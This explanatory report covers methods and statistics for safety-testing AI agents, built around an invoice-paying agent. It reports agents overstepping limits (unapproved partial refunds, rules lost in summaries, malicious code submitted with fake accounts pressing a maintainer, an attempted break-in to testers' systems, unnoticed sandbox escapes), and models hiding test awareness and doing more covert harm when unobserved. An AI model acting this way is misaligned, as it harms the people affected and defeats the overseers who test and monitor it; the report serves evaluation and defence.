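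Harm can build up over many steps without an attacker or a deceptive agent. Lotfi and Karim (2026), in *Securing Agentic AI*, describe a hospital agent that brings forward several discharges, each for a good reason, until together they violate the required observation period. In an experiment in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an operator asked for a $1,200 refund from an agent that could refund at most $500 at a time. The agent should have passed the request to someone with more authority. Over 60 trials, no refund exceeded $500, but the agent made nine partial refunds that the customer had not agreed to accept. The cap limited the size of each mistaken refund but did not stop the agent from issuing one instead of passing the request on.

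A step-level test would pass all three $9,000 payments. A trajectory-level test would reveal the problem if it added them up, but benchmarks that score trajectories do this only where their designers thought to include it. If the agent made the payments in three separate runs, even a test that totaled each run would miss the problem, and the company would have to check all of the system's payments for the day.

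### Rules that fade

When an agent loses track of its instructions over a long run, as OpenAI's models did, the software around the model can be part of the cause. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the record of a run grows too long, the software replaces the older part with a summary, a step developers call compaction. According to *Governance Decay* (2026), practitioners report triggering compaction after as few as 5,000 to 20,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). A 40-step run full of emails and invoices could easily reach that point.

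If compaction produces a summary that leaves out a rule, the agent carries on without it. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes an agent assigned to restore a failed service. The agent's summary kept the goal and the fact that an earlier version was available, but dropped the instruction to wait for the release owner's approval. In the experiments, agents crossed a limit in 87% of cases when the summary omitted it, and never when the summary kept it.

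Repeated summarising loses more information. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tested whether project decisions, such as a client's veto of a particular database, survived it. After three rounds, 46% of them were intact. The researchers had chosen decisions that departed from normal practice, and once the record of a decision disappeared, the model went back to the usual choice. Many company rules also depart from normal practice. An agent that has lost the rule "ring the supplier before paying a new account" will probably pay the invoice without ringing, because that seems normal.

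Agents can also stop following rules that are still in the conversation. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) compared instructions to do something with instructions not to do something, in a long software-repair conversation with no attacker. As the conversation grew, the models followed the prohibitions less reliably but kept following the positive instructions. The difference was significant in three of the four models with detailed data. This difference can falsely reassure supervisors. A clerk might see that the invoice agent still begins every report with the required heading and not notice that it has stopped following the ban on paying unverified accounts.

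An agent that loses its history can lose track of its work as well as its rules. *T1* (2026) describes a training campaign in which 98.3% of attempts at a full summary failed, and the agents received only a fragment of the record of what they had done. They repeated finished work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. An invoice agent that lost its history this way might pay the same bill twice.

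Short tests can't reveal this kind of drift because they end while the rules are still recent in the agent's context. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that most of the models tested did extremely well on single exchanges, but many drifted when the context was long. The company needs a trajectory-level test that uses the same summarising software as the real deployment, runs through several summaries, and only then gives the agent a chance to break a rule.

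### Several agents, and many copies of one

*Inherited Goal Drift* also warns that one agent can pick up another's drift from the text it receives. This is one reason why, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives an example of how a harmless handover can go wrong. A contractor asks a chatbot for a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot accurately passes the request to a booking agent. Nobody has mentioned the departure airport or the class of travel, so the booking agent assumes what is usually true of its customers and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Tests of either agent alone could easily have found nothing wrong.

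How agents are arranged affects how far an error spreads. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment with 29,000 runs in which researchers corrupted the messages between agents. Agents working in a chain or a hierarchy completed about 3% of their tasks, while those communicating as equals completed 53% because the correct information could still arrive by another route. About a fifth of the failures gave no immediate signal.

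Companies often add a second agent to check the first, but this helps only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose forged emails fool each agent one time in a hundred. If their mistakes are independent, a forgery gets past both one time in 10,000. If the same forgeries fool both, the rate stays at one in a hundred.

The evidence suggests that models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. For copies of a single model, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average correlation between errors of 0.68, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. Under a standard formula, N copies with correlation ρ are worth N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent opinions, so ten copies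 are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4.

Buying the checker from another developer may help less than expected. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. These correlations probably overstate the problem, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But errors also overlap on programming tasks, which have no such surprises. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of twelve models on 224 problems, in which a majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs' errors had been independent. The invoice company can measure the overlap by giving both agents the same past invoices, including known forgeries, and counting the cases both get wrong.

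Using identical copies also changes when harm occurs. With independent errors, the invoice agent has about 78 bad runs in a typical month, and rarely fewer than 60 or more than 100. Suppose instead that every error has a shared cause, such as a change to the bank's payment page that every copy misreads. If this happened about one month in 25 and spoiled all 2,000 of that month's runs, the long-term average would still be about 78 bad runs a month. But the company would see nothing wrong for perhaps two years and then face a repair bill of $4 million in a single month. Other companies using the same product could fail on the same day, and a thief who found an email that fooled one copy could send it to all of them.

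To find such a cause, the company has to run many copies together, change something they all depend on, such as the payment page, the invoice format or the model version, and count how many fail at once. Repeating a test thousands of times under the same conditions would not reveal it.

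## What tests of whole tasks show and miss

To find failures that develop over a run, a tester has to let the agent work through a whole task and then examine everything it did. The invoice company would start with a copy of its accounts system, invented suppliers, and a payment page that moves no money. It would give the agent a task, such as settling the week's invoices, and perhaps include a forged email among the genuine ones. Software would record every action and result. A judge, which can be a person, a fixed rule or another AI model, would then review the record and label the run safe or unsafe.

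A flaw in any of these parts can spoil the result. El Filali and Bedar point out that if the task description leaves out a file location that the grading software checks, the test measures guesswork. A fixed rule can establish exactly whether money went to the wrong account, but someone has to think of the rule first. An AI judge can consider anything in the record, but it has its own biases. Few companies can pay people to read thousands of long records, so the results depend a lot on how good the AI judges are.

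### How well AI judges read a long run

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on 596 records of agents at work with no attacker involved. In the dangerous ones, the agent makes a serious mistake, such as transferring money without confirming the recipient's account. Most of the records are synthetic. The researchers had an AI model write safe runs in 30 settings, including banking and travel booking, and then made dangerous versions by inserting one to three faults. They rebuilt the other 60 records from patterns seen in safety audits of office agents.

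Three people reviewed 1,147 candidate records and all agreed on 71% of them. The benchmark includes only records that all three accepted, so it leaves out the ambiguous ones that a company would find in its own files.

The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled 84.5% of the synthetic runs correctly, while trained people got 93.1% right. But 400 of those 536 runs are dangerous, so a judge that called every run dangerous would have scored 74.6%. The judges did much worse at finding the faulty step and naming exactly what was wrong with it. No model scored above 38 out of 100, while people scored 73.

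The judges also struggled when they saw only part of a run. The researchers cut the dangerous runs off just after the first risky action and mixed them with an equal number of harmless openings. The most accurate judge was right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge that does reasonably well on finished runs may therefore be a poor choice for stopping an agent partway through one.

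These runs also contain fewer actions than their step counts suggest. *HINTBench* reports an average of 24 steps per run, but apparently counts each message as a step. *AgentDoG2* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, counted fewer than seven tool calls per run in the published part of the same benchmark. The invoice agent takes 40 steps, each with its own action.

*AgentDoG2* introduces ATBench-Pro, which tests judges on 1,000 runs that average 49 tool calls. One judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, labelled 62.7% of these runs correctly, compared with 94.9% on an older benchmark with fewer than two calls per run. Length can't fully explain the drop, because DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did about equally well on both benchmarks.

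Accuracy also doesn't show whether a judge's mistakes are missed unsafe runs or false alarms. The published scores include F1, which equals 2C / (2C + E), where C is the number of unsafe runs the judge caught and E is its total number of errors. GPT-6.1 Sol made 373 errors and had an F1 of 0.678, so it caught about 393 unsafe runs. The scores imply that about 400 of the 1,000 runs are unsafe, so nearly all its errors were false alarms. The same calculation gives approximate error rates for other judges, including a small model that the laboratory trained as a judge.

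| Judge | Accuracy | Unsafe runs missed | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63% | 2% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82% | 15% | 20% |
| AgentDoG2 8B | 81% | 39% | 5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 83% | 37% | 3% |

GLM-5.3 is the most accurate judge in the study, but it missed more than a third of the unsafe runs. If an invoice company used it to certify its agent, many unsafe runs would pass. GPT-6.1 Sol would wrongly flag about 1,200 harmless runs a month, which clerks would then have to read. Before choosing a judge, the company should test several on runs its own staff have labelled, and count missed unsafe runs and false alarms separately.

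Predicting harm would be more useful than labeling it afterward. In *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) built a system to do this, using 10,000 conversations with chatbots, half of them harmful. It predicted 88.3% of the failures, on average 2.41 turns ahead, with a false alarm rate of 12.3%.

These were conversations in which someone was trying to extract forbidden content, so the results may not carry over to agents using tools. Even if they did, harmful runs are much rarer in an accounts department, so most of the system's alarms there would be false. Suppose 8 of the invoice agent's 2,000 monthly runs are harmful, as in the hopeful estimate with 90% of errors corrected. The system would catch 7 of them and raise about 245 false alarms. That might be tolerable if an alarm only delays a payment until a clerk checks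 it, but probably not if it shuts the agent down.

### What the label "unsafe" leaves out

*AgentDoG2* labels a run unsafe if and only if at least one of its steps is unsafe. If the judge looked at each step alone, this definition would exclude the harm that tests of whole runs are meant to find, such as three $9,000 payments that get round a $10,000 limit.

In practice the judge is also given the earlier steps, so it can label the second payment unsafe. The definition works for any harm that becomes visible at a particular step.

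Some harms have no single unsafe step. Suppose the invoice agent gets temporary access to a supplier's records and never gives it up. The problem is an omission, since every action it took was fine. *AgentDoG2* lists forgotten duties like this among the risks it covers, but a judge following the definition would have to pick some step to blame, perhaps the final report that the work is done. Or suppose the agent pays a dozen bills a few days early, each for a sensible reason, and leaves the company short of cash for wages. Unless someone has set a minimum balance, it is hard to say which payment was unsafe.

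The other two studies use similar definitions. *HINTBench* defines a safe run as one with no risky steps, and it creates its synthetic dangerous runs by putting faults into particular steps. Lin and colleagues label the first turn at which a conversation shows a risk from a predefined list. Their system combines evidence from many turns to forecast harm, but the harm must still appear at a particular turn and belong to a category chosen beforehand.

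A company can partly fill this gap by also labelling the outcome of each test run, comparing the final bank balance, supplier register and agent's permissions with what they should be. This would reveal the leftover access and the missing cash without anyone having to find a bad step. It would miss a run in which the agent tried something dangerous and failed, so the company needs the step labels too. To catch harm spread over several runs, the test has to keep the same accounts from one run to the next.

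### Bringing the test closer to real work

Testers can make a test realistic by replaying real work, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did in 2026. The tester takes the record of an earlier job, starts the agent at the beginning or partway through, and lets it continue. The invoice company could replay last quarter's invoices in the copy of its accounts system. It wouldn't have to invent the paperwork, and it already knows which payments were correct.

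A record of real work is harder to use as a test when the agent does something different from what happened originally. If the agent writes to a supplier whom nobody contacted at the time, the record contains no reply, so the tester has to make one up. *AgentDoG2* combines real records with simulation. It takes a real, harmless workflow, introduces a danger at a chosen point, and simulates everything after that. This produces one unsafe continuation and up to three safe ones, which differ only after the danger appears. Comparing them makes it easier to see whether a judge is reacting to the agent's conduct or only to the presence of something alarming.

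Problems are also as rare in replayed work as they were in the original, so a replay of a quarter's invoices may contain no forged email. Tests built from past incidents deal with this by starting from a known failure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built tests this way after the July 2026 tests in which Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

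Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the test as a simulation and ran the model again. As in the original incident, it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. The researchers also asked it directly about the limits of its task. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked, it said an attack would harm real people. Asking an agent what it would do therefore can't replace a test run.

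The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, which is a good reason for companies to learn from one another's incidents. If another firm's agent has already fallen for a forged email, the invoice company doesn't have to wait for its own agent to make the same mistake.

Repeating a test takes less work than designing a new one, and it shows whether the agent is consistent. METR runs every task six times, which shows how consistently an agent can complete it. But an agent that fails one run in ten still has a 53% chance of passing six in a row. Six runs with the same forged email also show little about how the agent would handle a different one.

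Long tests in realistic systems are slow and tend to break. METR says its roughly 1,000 runs per model should take about a day, but the process typically takes at least one to two weeks. The computers running the tests fail, some tasks turn out to need repairs, and people have to review runs in which the agent may have cheated.

A broken test can occasionally reveal more than a working one. The UK AISI describes a cybersecurity task that its staff had accidentally made impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems. Nobody had planned to test for that, and a more careful tester would not have created the situation. A company can include such situations on purpose. It could tell the invoice agent to clear the queue by five o'clock when one invoice has no matching supplier, and see whether the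 agent stops and asks. The company still can't test for situations nobody has imagined, but agents meet impossible tasks often enough at work that this one is easy to foresee.

### How long a task METR can measure

To calculate an agent's time horizon, METR pays skilled people to do most of its tasks and estimates how long the others would take them. It then fits a curve to the agent's results. If a task takes a person time t, the chance of success is

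P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The formula helps explain why METR doesn't publish a horizon for 99% reliability. Take an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. If its 80% horizon is a third as long, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 19 minutes. If its 80% horizon is a fifth as long, the 99% horizon is about three and a half minutes. So a modest change in the 80% horizon, which METR can measure, makes a fivefold difference to the 99% horizon, which is the one that matters to an accounts department.

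Performance on very long tasks has been hard to measure all year. In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more, but by March the collection was nearly too easy. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that there are few very long tasks and that METR has more often had to guess how long they take people.

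With so few hard tasks left, the method of analysis affects the result more. In March, METR reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human times could change an agent's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10%. The trend is therefore much better established than any one model's horizon.

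The same proportional increase in the length of tasks an AI system can complete can also represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for them. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

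In June, METR could not find an upper limit to Mythos 5's abilities with its hardest software tasks, and said it needed more of them. On 20 November it published an update with tasks that take people far longer than the old ones and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse where the work required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

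The old tasks are now too short for the best models. The new ones help, but METR's reviews of models before release now depend heavily on other evidence. For its September review of Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own. In its November review, METR called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on tasks whose results can be checked. It based that judgement primarily on one task, a contest to train a small language model on a limited budget, and on what Anthropic had told it.

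A time horizon can help an adopter decide whether an agent is worth trying on a long job, but it is of little use for deciding whether the job is safe. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a time horizon counts all failures the same, whether the agent stopped without doing harm or deleted customer records.

### When the agent suspects a test

All these tests assume that an agent behaves in them as it would at work. Evaluation awareness makes that doubtful. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of the episodes of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

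That figure comes from one model in one test. It counts every episode in which the model considered the possibility, even if it wasn't sure, and it doesn't show that the model then acted differently. An ordinary user's invoice task might prompt the same thought less often, or nearly as often.

Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to behaviour. In 43% of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, the model's internal workings showed signs of test awareness connected to a definite choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody outside the company can say how far to discount the good results.

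*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), an earlier talk by the head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it. This suggests that, if the pattern still holds, tests make agents look safer than they are.

An agent may recognize a test without mentioning it, so its silence doesn't show that it was unaware. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites results for Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The Chinese report adds that OpenAI found its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning once they knew they were being monitored.

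Agents can also get past a monitor that sees only their actions. In another AISI experiment, researchers had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes. Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, escaped the weakest sandbox without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of episodes, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all episodes. The experiment measured what the model could do when asked. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

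More realistic tests should be harder for an agent to recognize, which is another advantage of replaying real work. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that inconsistent data or odd responses from tools can reveal a test. A developer can also suppress the model's internal signs of awareness and see what changes, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. An adopter normally has no access to the model's internals, but it can compare the agent's behavior in the test with its behavior in the first weeks of supervised use. If the invoice agent asks a clerk for help in one out of five test runs but only one out of a hundred real runs with similar invoices, the company should stop relying on the test.

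### What to infer from a pass or a fail

A single failed run is enough to show that an agent can do something harmful, so a fail is usually more informative than a pass. The company should first read the record of the run, because the task may have been impossible or the judge may have raised a false alarm. If the agent did act harmfully, the company should not excuse it just because the agent wrote that everything was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence anyway, and Mythos 5 wrote the same thing when the people involved were real.

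The failure rate in a test is a poor guide to how often the harm will happen in real use, because testers deliberately choose difficult situations. An agent that obeys one forged email in 50 won't necessarily mishandle one invoice in 50. But the company now knows that a forged email can work, and a thief can send as many as they like. It should remove the agent's permission to change bank details, or require a phone call to the supplier first, and then repeat the test with different forgeries.

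A pass shows only that this version of the agent, with these tools and permissions, did nothing in these scenarios that the judge recognised as harmful. *HINTBench* warns against using good scores on it to relax human oversight or other safeguards, and the same caution applies to an agent that passes a test. If the invoice company's agent passes on realistic, varied runs, with a judge the company has checked against its own staff's judgments, the company has good reason to start a pilot with small payments to known suppliers, but not to remove the one-day hold on payments to new accounts.

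## How much a record without failures proves

Suppose the invoice agent passes its tests and then completes a pilot of 500 real runs, about a week's work, without causing harm. Its measured failure rate is zero, but an agent that causes harm in one of every thousand runs, on average, would still have a 61% chance of completing the pilot without harm. The company therefore can't assume the true rate is zero and can only calculate how high it might be.

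### The rule of three

As with steps, the chance that n independent runs in a row are all clean is (1 − p)^n, where p is now the chance that a run ends in harm. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would make so clean a record less than 5% likely. The highest rate that survives is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result called the *rule of three*.

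For 500 clean runs, the bound is 3/500, or 0.6%, which would mean 12 harmful runs a month. Rates below the bound are easy to miss. If the true rate were 0.4%, or 8 harmful runs a month, the pilot would have no harmful runs about 13% of the time.

The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct upper bound. It doesn't mean that this agent has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below 0.6%. That chance depends partly on what the company had reason to believe before the pilot, which the rule of three doesn't take into account.

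A short record without failures proves very little. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents may do, examines a rule that gives an agent more freedom after ten clean approvals, and finds that the failure rate could still be as high as 25.9% at that point. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for a benchmark of agents that operate computer networks, uses the rule of three to calculate that claiming an agent does damage less than 1% of the time requires a few hundred clean runs in each condition.

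The invoice company would need 30,000 runs without a failure to show that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. At 2,000 runs a month, that would take fifteen months. If one run failed, it would need about 47,000 runs in total.

### Failures that nobody notices

A run counts as clean when nobody has noticed any harm. Suppose people and software notice only a share d of the harmful runs. Each run then produces a noticed failure with probability p × d, and the clean record limits that product instead of p itself. The bound becomes

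p ≤ 3 / (n × d)

If the company notices half of its harmful runs, then after 500 runs with no harm noticed, the rate of harmful runs could still be as high as 1.2%, or 24 a month. If it relies on a judge that misses 37% of unsafe runs, as GLM-5.3 did in *AgentDoG2*, the rate could be as high as about 0.95%.

The company can estimate d by planting errors and counting how many its staff catch, but a small trial gives only a rough estimate. If clerks catch 10 of 20 planted errors, d could plausibly be from 27% to 73%, which puts the bound between 0.8% and 2.2%.

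An average value of d can also hide a kind of harm that nobody catches. A clerk may spot a duplicate payment the next morning, while a payment to a thief may go unnoticed until the real supplier complains a month later. If the company stops checking the pilot's results after a week, its d for stolen payments is close to zero, and the pilot puts no useful limit on how often they happen. The company should wait for the suppliers' next statements before it counts any run as clean.

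### When the record stops applying

The rule of three assumes that the pilot is a random sample of future work. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to use its reliability in one environment to calculate its reliability in another. The same problem arises when an agent moves from small invoices to large ones, or from familiar suppliers to new ones.

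A pilot that includes every kind of work can still include too few runs of one kind to show that it is safe. Suppose 5% of runs involve a payment to a new account. A 500-run pilot would contain about 25 of them, and if all 25 were clean, a failure rate of up to 11% would still be plausible for such payments. The $5 million loss would probably come from this group, which the company has learned the least about.

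If clerks review each payment during the pilot and reject the bad ones, the record shows how often the agent and the clerk fail together, but the company wants to know how often the agent would fail alone. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* says that "a clean run is evidence about the reviewer, not about the agent." The company can recover some of the missing information by recording what the agent proposed before the clerk reviewed it and counting every harmful proposal as a failure.

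A new version of the agent puts the whole record in doubt. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a fix may introduce a new fault, and the only way they see to gain high confidence in the repaired program is to run it for a long time. Agents also change in ways that are easier to overlook than a new model. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, lists changes to prompts, memories, tools and workflows, some of which agents now make themselves. Lonkar proposes freezing each changed version and testing it on cases that played no part in producing it.

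The 500 runs also took only about five working days. A shared fault like the misread payment page spoils every run on the day it occurs, so the company has only five observations of whether such faults occur. Five clean days are consistent with a fault that occurs on up to 45% of days. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers a way to reason about tests that may be related, but no calculation can supply the missing evidence from days when the company didn't run the agent. For faults like this, 500 runs spread over three months are much better evidence than 500 runs in a week.

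### Looking more than once

The 5% error rate also assumes that the company chooses one test, runs it once and accepts the result. Suppose it instead lets the agent work alone after 500 clean runs in a row, and restarts the count after every failure. An agent with a 0.6% failure rate has only a 5% chance of passing on the first attempt, but if it can keep trying, it will eventually pass, after an average of about 3,200 runs, or seven weeks. If the rule is ten clean approvals in a row, an agent that fails one time in four qualifies after an average of 67 runs.

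Less obvious versions of the mistake have smaller effects. A pilot of about 790 runs with one failure supports the same 0.6% bound as 500 runs with none. A company that sees one failure in its first 500 runs may therefore extend the pilot to 790 and accept the agent if nothing else goes wrong. An agent with a 0.6% failure rate would pass either test alone 5% of the time, but it would pass 7.6% of the time if the company used the second test after the agent failed the first.

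A record without failures is weaker evidence if the company tested several versions of the agent. If ten versions all have a failure rate of 0.6% and each gets its own 500-run pilot, there is a 40% chance that at least one will finish without a failure, and the company will naturally choose that one.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among all the tests the company expects to run. With ten versions, each gets 0.5%, and the 3 in the rule of three becomes 5.3, so each version needs about 880 clean runs instead of 500. Lonkar divides the permitted error this way among both versions and measures, and also rechecks the evaluator for each version, since a change in the agent's style may affect how well the evaluator judges it. Lonkar has tried the scheme only in a statistical simulation. A company that wants to watch results as they arrive can use *confidence sequences*, which are bounds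 that remain valid however often someone looks, though they are wider than the bound for a single planned look.

### The limits of testing

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so rare, about one in a billion flight hours, that nobody expects one in the whole life of an aircraft type. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered what it would take to demonstrate such a rate. If a program had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

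Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem, because the common faults show up first and the rare ones remain. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the average time between failures grew less than fourfold with nearly twelve times as much testing.

They also worked out what someone with no prior knowledge should expect after a clean record. If a program has run for a time t₀ without failure, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t), so it has a 50% chance of lasting as long again. By this formula, after 500 clean runs the invoice agent has only a 20% chance of completing the next month's 2,000 runs without a harmful one.

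*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, made the argument famous for driverless cars. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse, its developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

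One could choose a fleet larger than 100 cars and cover the 8.8 billion miles sooner, but someone would have to let the cars onto the road before their record could show whether they were safe. On a mailing list for safety engineers, a critic calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation in the first place. Agent developers face the same difficulty, because a product with thousands of customers builds up a long record quickly, but the early customers bear the risk while it does.

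Agents have one advantage over aircraft. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that act rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time, and an agent working on a copy of the accounts system nearly fits that exception. If a run takes half an hour, 100 copies of the invoice agent could finish 30,000 simulated runs in about six days instead of fifteen months. Someone would still have to judge the results, and a judge that wrongly flags 3% of safe runs would produce about 900 false alarms. The company would also have to believe that its simulated invoices and thieves resemble the real ones. For the failure rates an accounts department cares about, realism and judging are likely to limit testing before computing time does.

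### Adding what is already known

Western civil aviation regulators accept proof of good design practice in place of statistics on design faults, while Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both good practice and independent checks, including statistical testing. *Conservative Bayesian inference* combines evidence of good practice with statistical evidence. An assessor starts with a few beliefs they can defend, assumes the worst about everything else, and updates the result as the system operates.

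Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, who helped develop the method, give its simplest formula in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024). Suppose an assessor is confident, with probability P, that the failure rate is no higher than L, and is sure that it is no higher than H even if that claim is wrong. The chance of failure on the next run is then at most

P × L + (1 − P) × H

Suppose the invoice company is 80% sure that its agent does harm in at most 1 run in 10,000, and certain that the rate is no worse than 1 in 100. The formula gives 0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.01 ≈ 0.21%, or about four harmful runs a month. Nearly all of that comes from the second term, the chance that the company is wrong about its agent. Claiming a rate of 1 in a million instead would hardly change the total, but better reasons for believing the original claim would reduce it a good deal.

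Clean runs then lower the figure. After 500 of them, an agent with a 1% failure rate is no longer the main concern, because it would almost certainly have failed by now. The worst case is now an agent with a failure rate of about 0.2%, which is low enough that it could have avoided failing in the pilot. The bound on the chance that the next run fails drops to about 0.027%, or roughly one harmful run every two months. If the company had been only 50% sure at the start, the bound after the same pilot would be 0.066%. These figures average over the company's own uncertainty about the failure rate, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.6% from the rule of three.

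The calculation assumes that runs are independent and alike, and that the company has good grounds for its 80%. The second assumption is weaker for AI agents. Bishop and colleagues suggest that companies and regulators study how often, and how badly, past safety claims were wrong. For agents that history is short and includes the checks at Anthropic and OpenAI that missed serious failures, so a company would have trouble defending a P close to 1.

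An earlier paper, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022), uses the method to forecast. It calculates a *confidence horizon*, the amount of future operation for which a clean record supports a chosen level of confidence. In the simplest case, the assessor starts with some confidence that the system has no dangerous faults. To be 95% confident of 2,000 clean runs after a pilot of 500, the invoice company would have had to be about 91% sure beforehand that its agent was faultless. Hardly anyone could be that sure about a language model, and the researchers don't expect it for cars on public roads either. They suggest using confidence in a very low failure rate instead, which can support a forecast for a limited period.

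For the driverless car, the requirement falls from 275 million miles to 69 million if the developer is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than the target. Strigini concedes that confidence after safe operation "depends heavily on what confidence you can have before it".

The method can also carry part of a record over to new conditions. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a driverless car that has operated safely in winter and will now operate in summer. If an assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count for as much as about 120 summer ones. The car stays the same in this example, so it doesn't show how much of the invoice company's record would carry over to a new model. But it suggests that a record can lose most of its value even when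 the new conditions are probably no more dangerous.

### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

A pass-or-fail record doesn't show how close the agent came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) recover some of this information by giving a model the same request many times. A model that almost always refuses a request may still give a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. They measure the probability of a harmful answer for each request in a small test, then use the requests with the highest probabilities to predict the risk from a much larger number of requests.

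Their formula concerns the value of p that only one request in n exceeds. They convert p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and find that for large n the scores fall close to a straight line:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to larger n. Suppose the invoice company tests 1,000 forged emails. The most dangerous 1% each fool the agent at least once in 10,000 attempts, and the most dangerous 0.1% at least once in 1,000. On the extended line, the worst email in 100,000 should fool the agent about 2% of the time, even though a test that tried each of the 1,000 emails once would probably have found no failures.

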